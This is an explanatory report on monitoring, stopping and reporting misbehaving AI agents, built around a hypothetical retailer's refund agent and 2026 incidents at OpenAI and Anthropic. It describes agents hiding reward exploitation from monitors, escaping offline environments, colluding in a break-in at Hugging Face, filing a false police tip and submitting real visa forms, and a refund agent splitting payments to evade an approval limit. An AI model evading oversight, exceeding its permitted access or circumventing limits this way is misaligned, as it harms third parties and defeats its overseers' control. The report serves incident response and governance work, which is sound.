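Monitoring during training can also teach a model to hide misbehavior. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. When a monitor flags a training example, the company therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged, so the model gains nothing by deceiving the monitor.

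External deployment gets less human review. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers, which is constrained by privacy and technical limits, does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. In some products, the system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A retailer that uses such a model should set up those alerts and decide who responds to them, because it can't assume that OpenAI's staff will review flagged cases.

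OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack to test the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result, and that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July tests. The replay is a reasonable check that the system can recognise a known attack, but the engineers who improved it already knew what that attack looked like.

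### From an alarm to a stop

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This rule rightly makes stopping the agent the default when a tired employee can't decide what an alert means.

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been offline. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

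Stopping the run took much longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the automatic stop failed, which left staff confused about whether the run should have stopped at all. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed. A clear order to stop and a working switch could have saved more than two hours, while faster detection could have saved at most about 15 minutes.

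The same delay would be expensive for the retailer. If the agent pays 3,000 refunds a day at an even rate, it pays about 310 in two and a half hours. Holding each payment for 30 minutes would let staff cancel only the last 60 or so.

OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, dates the restart to October 1 and counts this as the company's second pause in three months. The first, in August, lasted two weeks.

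In November, OpenAI introduced *Control Room*, a central way to stop its research jobs. The model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after the decision to stop a job. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission before producing more output. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

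CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that under this design a research program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model. The design therefore does not rely on each program to stop itself. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests, which engineers call failing closed. The retailer could apply the same principle to its checking program, so that a crash delays refunds instead of letting them all through unchecked.

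The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, most of the delay came before an effective stop order, so the new switch would have helped only if the monitor or the staff had used it promptly. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms.

Outsiders have begun to check how much the monitoring covers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If bad actions were equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of those in the traffic it covers would catch about 68% to 85% overall. They may be more common in unmonitored traffic, because an agent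 trying to avoid detection could exploit the gaps.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess both alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The most useful results would be the share of planted bad actions that the monitors catch, the number of false alarms for each real alarm, and the time before somebody stops the model.

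## Responding to incidents and reporting them

One Saturday evening in December, the refund agent has a long queue of claims above $200, which need staff approval. At 6 p.m. it starts paying $600 claims as three refunds of $200. Each refund looks valid on its own and has its own reference number, so the payment system accepts it. By the time a supervisor notices at 11 p.m., the agent has paid 60 claims this way, for a total of $36,000, some of which the retailer did not owe.

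When an AI agent does something nobody told it to do, staff have to stop it, find out what happened, tell the people affected and decide when to switch it back on. In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for this kind of incident on October 16, 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

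In the title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not the term's usual sense of AI far beyond human ability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The agencies' "SI agent" is a generative model with tools that let it act on its own, which describes the refund agent well enough.

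### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The purpose of these safeguards must be to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policy can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The split refunds qualify because they bypassed the rule that staff approve large claims.

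"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the agent pays a claim because of a forged supervisor's note in a photo, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. The retailer loses the same amount either way, but the fix is different. Staff may not know for days whether the action was instructed, so it makes sense to respond before classifying the event.

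The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, while an agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident.

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the payment system had rejected the second and third payments on each claim, the retailer would have had 60 near-misses and no loss from splitting.

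NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set severity scores before an incident occurs, but leave a common scale to future work. The retailer can write its own in an afternoon. A single wrong payment might wait until Monday, but a leaked address or a bypassed payment limit requires a call to the head of payments at home.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Outsiders may notice a problem before the retailer's own monitoring detects it, so the practices include a channel through which they can report it. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. A bank clerk who notices three identical refunds on one card should be able to reach someone at the retailer who understands the message.

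Once staff know about the problem, they have to stop more than the one chat. A law firm's summary in National Law Review lists the steps: shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent used, and remove anything that could restart it or let it back in. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For example, closing the refund agent's chats would not cancel orders it had already sent to the payment system. If that system holds each payment for 30 minutes, staff can still cancel the payments on about six of the 60 claims.

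The shutdown policy should also cover failures of the safeguards, because nobody can tell whether an agent is behaving properly when its monitor has crashed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* includes monitor outages and tampering among the events that should trigger the policy.

Stopping an agent quickly can destroy the evidence of what it did. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that an organisation deletes after each task, so that an agent can't leave anything on them for later. But deleting a machine also deletes the logs stored on it. The retailer should set up its system to copy the logs elsewhere before it deletes a machine, because staff may forget to do this during an incident late on a Saturday night.

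Evidence worth keeping includes the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the environment the agent worked in, time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, and the actions that safeguards rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no harm. In the retailer's case, they might show that the agent first tried to pay $600 at once and began to split the claims only after being refused. The retailer can't save its supplier's weights, but it can record the model version and ask the supplier to keep a copy.

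Investigators need these records partly because they may not be able to reproduce the incident. If the agent splits a claim in 2% of attempts under the same conditions, there is a 36% chance that 50 replays will produce no split. Investigators would need about 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single clean replay is therefore almost no evidence that the problem has gone away.

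Keeping this much adds to the privacy risk of complete logs, a tension that workshop participants also raised, according to MeriTalk. The retailer could keep everything from the Saturday evening in a restricted folder with a deletion date, and continue deleting ordinary chats on its usual schedule.

### Finding the cause and telling those affected

The agent's explanation of why it split the claims may be a useful lead, but a made-up explanation can sound as fluent as a true one. The practices call for people to verify the key facts, and for a cross-check by a model from a different family than the agent's. Investigators should also look at similar agents, which may have done the same thing or have the same gap in their controls.

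An explanation that says only "the agent misbehaved" is not much use, because it leaves out causes that have different owners in the risk register. In this incident, the payment system limited each refund but not the total for an order. The approval queue was long because nobody had planned staffing for Christmas. The incident lasted five hours because supervisors read the evening's chats only at the end of their shift.

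The retailer shouldn't wait for the full explanation before telling those affected. A first message can give the time of the event, what the agent did, what the recipient should check and whom to call. The agencies advise notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were only a route to the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. The retailer might notify its bank and the customers whose claims the agent mishandled. It might also notify the model's supplier, because other shops may use the same model with the same kind of limit.

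### Restarting and publishing

Before restarting a system after an incident, the team should rebuild it from verified versions, patch the weakness, and confirm that the monitors, logs, shutdown switch and permission limits all work, according to National Law Review. The team should then check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the decision to restart and the residual risk.

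In the retailer's replay, a new limit on the total refunded per order should stop all 60 claims. The engineers should also test variations, such as refunds spread over two days or two orders, because a fix can stop the recorded incident without stopping similar ones.

When an incident happens during training, the agencies call for "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the behaviour involved nor makes it harder to detect next time. For example, training a model on the investigators' verdicts could teach it to hide the behaviour. Penalising the model for what a monitor flags can have the same effect.

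The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as possible. For the retailer, a notice to customers may be enough. Frontier developers have a wider audience, because other companies build similar agents and the agents may harm people who aren't customers.

OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment incidents in September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case and request public disclosure, and technical staff then decide on the request. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how the company found out and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has fixed or fully explained the behaviour, which removes a common reason for delay. It released six reports with the new rules, and The Standard dates the earliest case to October 2025, almost a year before.

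The rules followed an argument about what was worth disclosing. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The reported activity would probably count as a control incident under the agencies' definition, since agents that take over someone else's website have almost certainly strayed from their intended task.

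### Five incidents in 2026

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on July 20.

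Anthropic announced on July 30 that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests (PBS News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and attributes all four to a configuration error that connected the models to the real internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests and makes the isolation more important. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

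Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case, a break-in from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

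This is only partly reassuring. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each serious case would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The engineers also knew what the four looked like. Planting a few dozen varied, invented break-ins among the transcripts would better measure what the search misses.

An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The article doesn't date either event, so readers can't use it to check the figure, which deserves less weight than the ones below.

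An unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 visa applications in May and August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The process failed because nothing kept the test off the live website and nobody noticed the May applications before the model submitted more in August.

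On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, but the page gave no such description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone.

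The police found the false tip that Claude submitted marked as spam, and the website had never forwarded it to them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The department said this limited the impact but did not make fabricated evidence in a homicide case less serious.

Anthropic disclosed the last two cases on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but safeguards outside Anthropic kept the impact minimal. The State Department didn't process incomplete applications, and the tip site caught the spam. A more capable model might have completed the visa forms. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations,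 which addresses the cause on its side.

### Where the time went

Three intervals measure how quickly an organisation responds: from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying those affected, and from that notice to publication.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days for OpenAI to trace it to its agents | Hugging Face already knew | OpenAI disclosed its part in July; technical report on August 26 |
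| Anthropic's fourth evaluation case | About 7 months (January to August) | Before September 9 | Published September 9, less than six weeks after detection |
| Medicare portal | 84 days from breach to notice, as TechRadar reports it | Included in the 84 days | No date in TechRadar |
| Visa forms | About 1 to 5 months | About two weeks at most | Published by October 9 |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

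The Philadelphia figures are the most reliable. The police department dates the tip to July 18 and Anthropic's discovery of it to September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on Wednesday, October 7, and published its account that Friday. For the visa forms, a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* places Anthropic's discovery of the incidents in late September.

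The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and nearly all of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. If the company had told the police within 72 hours of finding it, the total delay would have fallen from 81 days to 75. Checking the transcripts within a week of every run that touched a live website would have cut the delay by more than two months. TechRadar reports a similar delay at Google, which took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

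Victims also lose evidence during long delays, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under such a policy, Services Australia would have had six days left to save the relevant records, and Philadelphia would have had nine. Logs of the visa applications from May would already have been deleted.

### What the rules require

Legal reporting deadlines differ in length and in what triggers them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A federal rule for critical infrastructure companies is nearly final and should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

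| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
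| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred |
| Planned federal cyber rule | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The company reasonably believes that a substantial cyber incident has occurred |

Every deadline in the table runs from when someone discovers the incident. A developer can therefore take seven months to notice a break-in and still meet every deadline, while one that searches its transcripts diligently will have more to report. Regulators could correct this by also asking when the incident happened and why any delay in finding it occurred.

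The reporting triggers are also narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model when it causes death or bodily injury, and a few other severe cases. The false tip and the visa forms would almost certainly fall outside it. The planned federal rule covers many more companies, but it requires reports from the company that suffers the intrusion. Hugging Face might have had to report the July attack, while OpenAI's duty as the source would be much less clear.

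On October 9, White House officials announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the government's new Super Intelligence Force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting these incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warned the May workshop against reporting deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The Forum's members would have to meet the deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones, but filling in reports does take engineers' time away from urgent work such as shutting down an agent. A reasonable compromise is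 a short first notice followed by fuller reports, and the planned federal rule already provides for supplements when a company learns more.

### Near-misses and the fear of lawsuits

In the week before the retailer's Saturday incident, the payment system rejected 45 attempts by the agent to pay more than $200. No money left the account, so nobody reported them. Anyone who had read the rejections together would have seen that the agent was trying to exceed its limit as the queue grew.

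Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure. With enough reports, managers could see which safeguards catch problems and which odd behaviours rarely lead to harm. This works only if managers don't treat a rise in reports as a sign of poor performance. If a retailer gives bonuses for fewer near-misses, supervisors will stop recording them.

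The number of reports is a poor guide to how often incidents occur. OpenAI cautions that its six cases are individual examples and do not indicate how often its models misbehave. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, but puts the likely total at more than 80. A developer with many reports may have worse models than its competitors, or it may be better at finding incidents.

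A stronger reason for silence is that candid reports can end up in court. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. According to the summary in National Law Review, the federal practices don't mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. The summary advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. It also says the new definitions are likely to affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that opponents request in lawsuits.

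That advice is sensible for one company, but it could leave everyone else with little to learn from. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read an incident report will write a shorter one. Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

One way to encourage companies to report near-misses would be to bar the use of a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. A company would lose little by reporting, and it could not hide a fact by putting it in a report. This works best for near-misses because they have no victim. When an AI agent has harmed somebody, that person needs to know what happened and may have a right to compensation, so protection for the report should be narrower and should never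 delay notifying the victim.

### Organisations that were not running the agent

The Philadelphia police had no AI agent to monitor or shut down, and a TechRadar article argues that the federal practices neglect organisations in this position. The practices are written mainly for companies that are training or testing agents. But by the article's count, about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was doing either when it was hit.

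The criticism is partly unfair, since the practices include notifying outside victims and helping their responders, but victims are left to work out the rest. The monitoring list covers the model, its software, the machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on somebody else's system. Those may be the only trace the victim can see, and a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. The gap is real, although the author works for a company that sells this kind of security.

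NIST has plans that could fill part of this gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST may also split its main incident guide into two parts, one for cyber incidents and the other for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST has not set a deadline for either.

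The retailer could easily become such a victim. Suppose a developer tests a shopping agent on live websites, and the agent files 400 false refund claims at the retailer over a weekend. The retailer can prepare by publishing an address for incident reports, checking it daily, and keeping its access logs for a year. If the developer takes 84 days to get in touch, staff can still find the claims, reverse the refunds and check whether the agent opened any accounts they don't know about.

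## Who decides, who checks and what the rules require

After the Saturday when the refund agent split 60 claims, the retailer's directors will ask who approved the agent and whose job it was to question that approval. Many companies divide this work into three lines of defence. The people who build and run a system manage its risks day to day. A separate group challenges their estimates and decisions. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check that both groups are doing theirs.

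### Builders, challengers and auditors

At the retailer, the builders include the engineers, the head of payments and the customer-service manager. The company's risk manager could challenge them, and the auditors who already check its accounts could examine the agent once a year. Assigning these roles changes little unless each group has the means to do its job.

The challengers need the authority to stop a release. Suppose the risk manager notices before launch that all the test requests came from last spring, and wants to delay the launch until the team has tested the agent on Christmas returns. If she can only advise, her objection may be ignored. If the launch needs her signature, the operations director has to overrule her in writing and explain the decision to the board. The builders need authority too, because the supervisor on duty on Saturday night should be able to switch off the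 refund tool without finding a director first.

Challengers should also be independent of product targets. Suppose the agent is meant to save the customer-service department $2 million a year, and that department pays the risk manager. If she asked for a six-week delay, her own department would lose about $230,000 in savings. She may still object, but she will be tempted to ask for something smaller. Moving her job to the finance department would reduce that pressure.

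Challengers and auditors need the original evidence, including failed test runs and refused claims, because a summary from the project team leaves out whatever the team didn't notice. An audit of this evidence can be small. If the risk register lists 40 safeguards and the team has never tested ten of them, an auditor who picks eight at random and asks for the test results has about a 92% chance of finding at least one untested safeguard.

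The auditors need to be able to report to the board without going through the managers whose work they examined. Otherwise, those managers may soften a finding such as "three of the eight safeguards have no test results" to "good progress on testing" before the directors read it.

Having three groups can also make each of them less careful. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security. Builders may take more chances because they expect a challenger to catch their mistakes, and a challenger may accept a weak test because the auditors will look at it later. Keeping the builders accountable for any harm helps, which is one reason to name an owner for each hazard. A company too small to have a risk manager can combine some of these jobs, as long as nobody audits their own work.

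### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU rules on severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Within the group, OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the EU code of practice. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

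Before a release, OpenAI staff test whether the model has reached a level of dangerous capability that the company set in advance. They then make a "holistic judgment" that also considers red-teaming, expert advice and the quality of the tests. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold.

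An auditor can use that record to compare the conditions with what happened after the release. The decision is harder to check because the framework doesn't specify how likely a severe harm has to be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of the work of questioning decisions. The framework lets it make recommendations but does not mention a veto. Legal and compliance staff review whether the company follows its own procedures. Outside auditors examine OpenAI's information security, but the framework describes no similar audit of decisions to release a model. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their opinion on those decisions.

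OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish directors. It publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and it reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. The framework doesn't state whether the directors can reject a change. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's other safety policy, for more detail on release decisions.

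A developer that hires its own examiner can choose a lenient one. Anthropic has dealt with this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. Since April 29, 2026, the trust has had to approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects for its Risk Reports, which are the company's published assessments of severe risks. The trust can also request a review, and the company must brief it regularly. A reviewer should be able to accept a conclusion and still criticise the argument for it. METR did this when it questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

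Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also included Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. A language model may well find errors in a long argument, but Claude's approval is no substitute for an outsider's, because Anthropic trained Claude and Claude is the product under assessment.

### What is voluntary and what binds

Most rules on severe AI risks apply to frontier developers, and several are voluntary. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

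| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Nothing compulsory; it offers guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants a certificate | A documented system for managing AI, with regular internal audits | A certification body, which can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
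| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can impose fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria | The AI Office, which treats it as a way to show compliance with the Act |
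| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and follow it | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |

A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract. The retailer could refuse to buy from a supplier that has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or require the supplier to tell it about failed audits. The retailer should also read suppliers' claims closely. For example, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, which is a weaker claim than saying it holds a certificate.

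SB 53 is unusual because it lets a state enforce rules that a company wrote for itself. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies involved. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than an hour. What would count as a violation is also legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so the law may encourage developers to write vague rules.

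Developers can also keep their stronger promises in a separate document. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline" legal requirements and its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker compliance framework, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions, including delaying a model and backing SB 53.

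A company can reasonably keep its legally enforceable commitments in one document and its other goals in another. If it could be fined for missing any goal it published, its lawyers would tell it to publish fewer goals. But readers should check which document a promise is in before relying on that promise.

California's law doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor to check that they follow their frameworks. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits. The effect of any audit law depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and who has to act on the findings. New York's RAISE Act will add another set of state rules in January.

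### The White House accord and its deadlines

The AI Responsibility Accord of September 29, 2026, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, so that the models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An outside auditor assesses the monitoring and the internal team's work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

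This arrangement resembles the three lines of defence model, and one of its strengths is that the auditor can report to the board. The internal team is the weakest part because it has to judge its own repairs to monitoring systems, so the outside auditor should check those repairs first.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. If each company writes its own minimum, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets its standard even if that standard is too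 low.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but other laws still apply. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. A company that advertises a safety check it doesn't carry out could face a deception claim even if no law required the check. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

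Ferguson is a vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. According to Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from its creation on October 4, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Many rules refer to the developers' own frameworks, so it matters what those frameworks contain. In a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

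The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for adopting every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

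Governance has the largest gap, and it is probably the easiest to close. A company can appoint a risk officer or give its auditors access to the board without any new science, because other industries have done so for decades. The gap in analysis is harder to close. Even a company that copied all its competitors' best work would meet well under half of the criteria, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to meet some of them.

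All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard to match a level of danger to a required level of protection. The companies had plans for weapons and hacking, but most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed, and few had a process for finding them. For loss of control over a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.

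Independent oversight was just as weak. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and only three other companies mentioned a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not match what companies do. A company that scored 8% may run careful checks it has never published, and a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing its practices. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and had to use their own judgement. Three of them also helped write the risk management framework that supplied the criteria, so someone with a different view of good practice might rank the companies differently. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can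 check where they disagree. The scores predate the 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy.

Some ratings cover more than these documents. The AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute, covers 33 indicators in six areas of company practice. But evaluators usually need a company's private data to learn what it actually does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review that used such data, which METR published on November 5. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

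Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. That is a fair reason to keep a method secret, but the public still has to take METR's word, and METR depends on the company to give it access again. Evaluators with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position.

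### Promises with room to move

Suppose the retailer's policy says that managers "may consider pausing the agent where appropriate". A manager who does nothing after a day with 12 wrong refunds has followed the policy. A stricter version could require the head of payments to switch off the refund tool on any day with four or more wrong refunds, and to get the risk manager's written consent before switching it back on. If the agent averages one wrong refund a day, chance alone would trigger this rule about seven times a year. Those stops would be needless, but everybody would know what the policy required.

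Stelling and colleagues found the looser kind of wording in most frameworks, including for decisions as important as pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Developers have a reason to avoid precise rules, which may turn out to be wrong for models that don't exist yet. But they could write precise rules and publish their reasons when they change them. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

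Anthropic's policy is the best-known case of a precise promise that changed. Until February 2026, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

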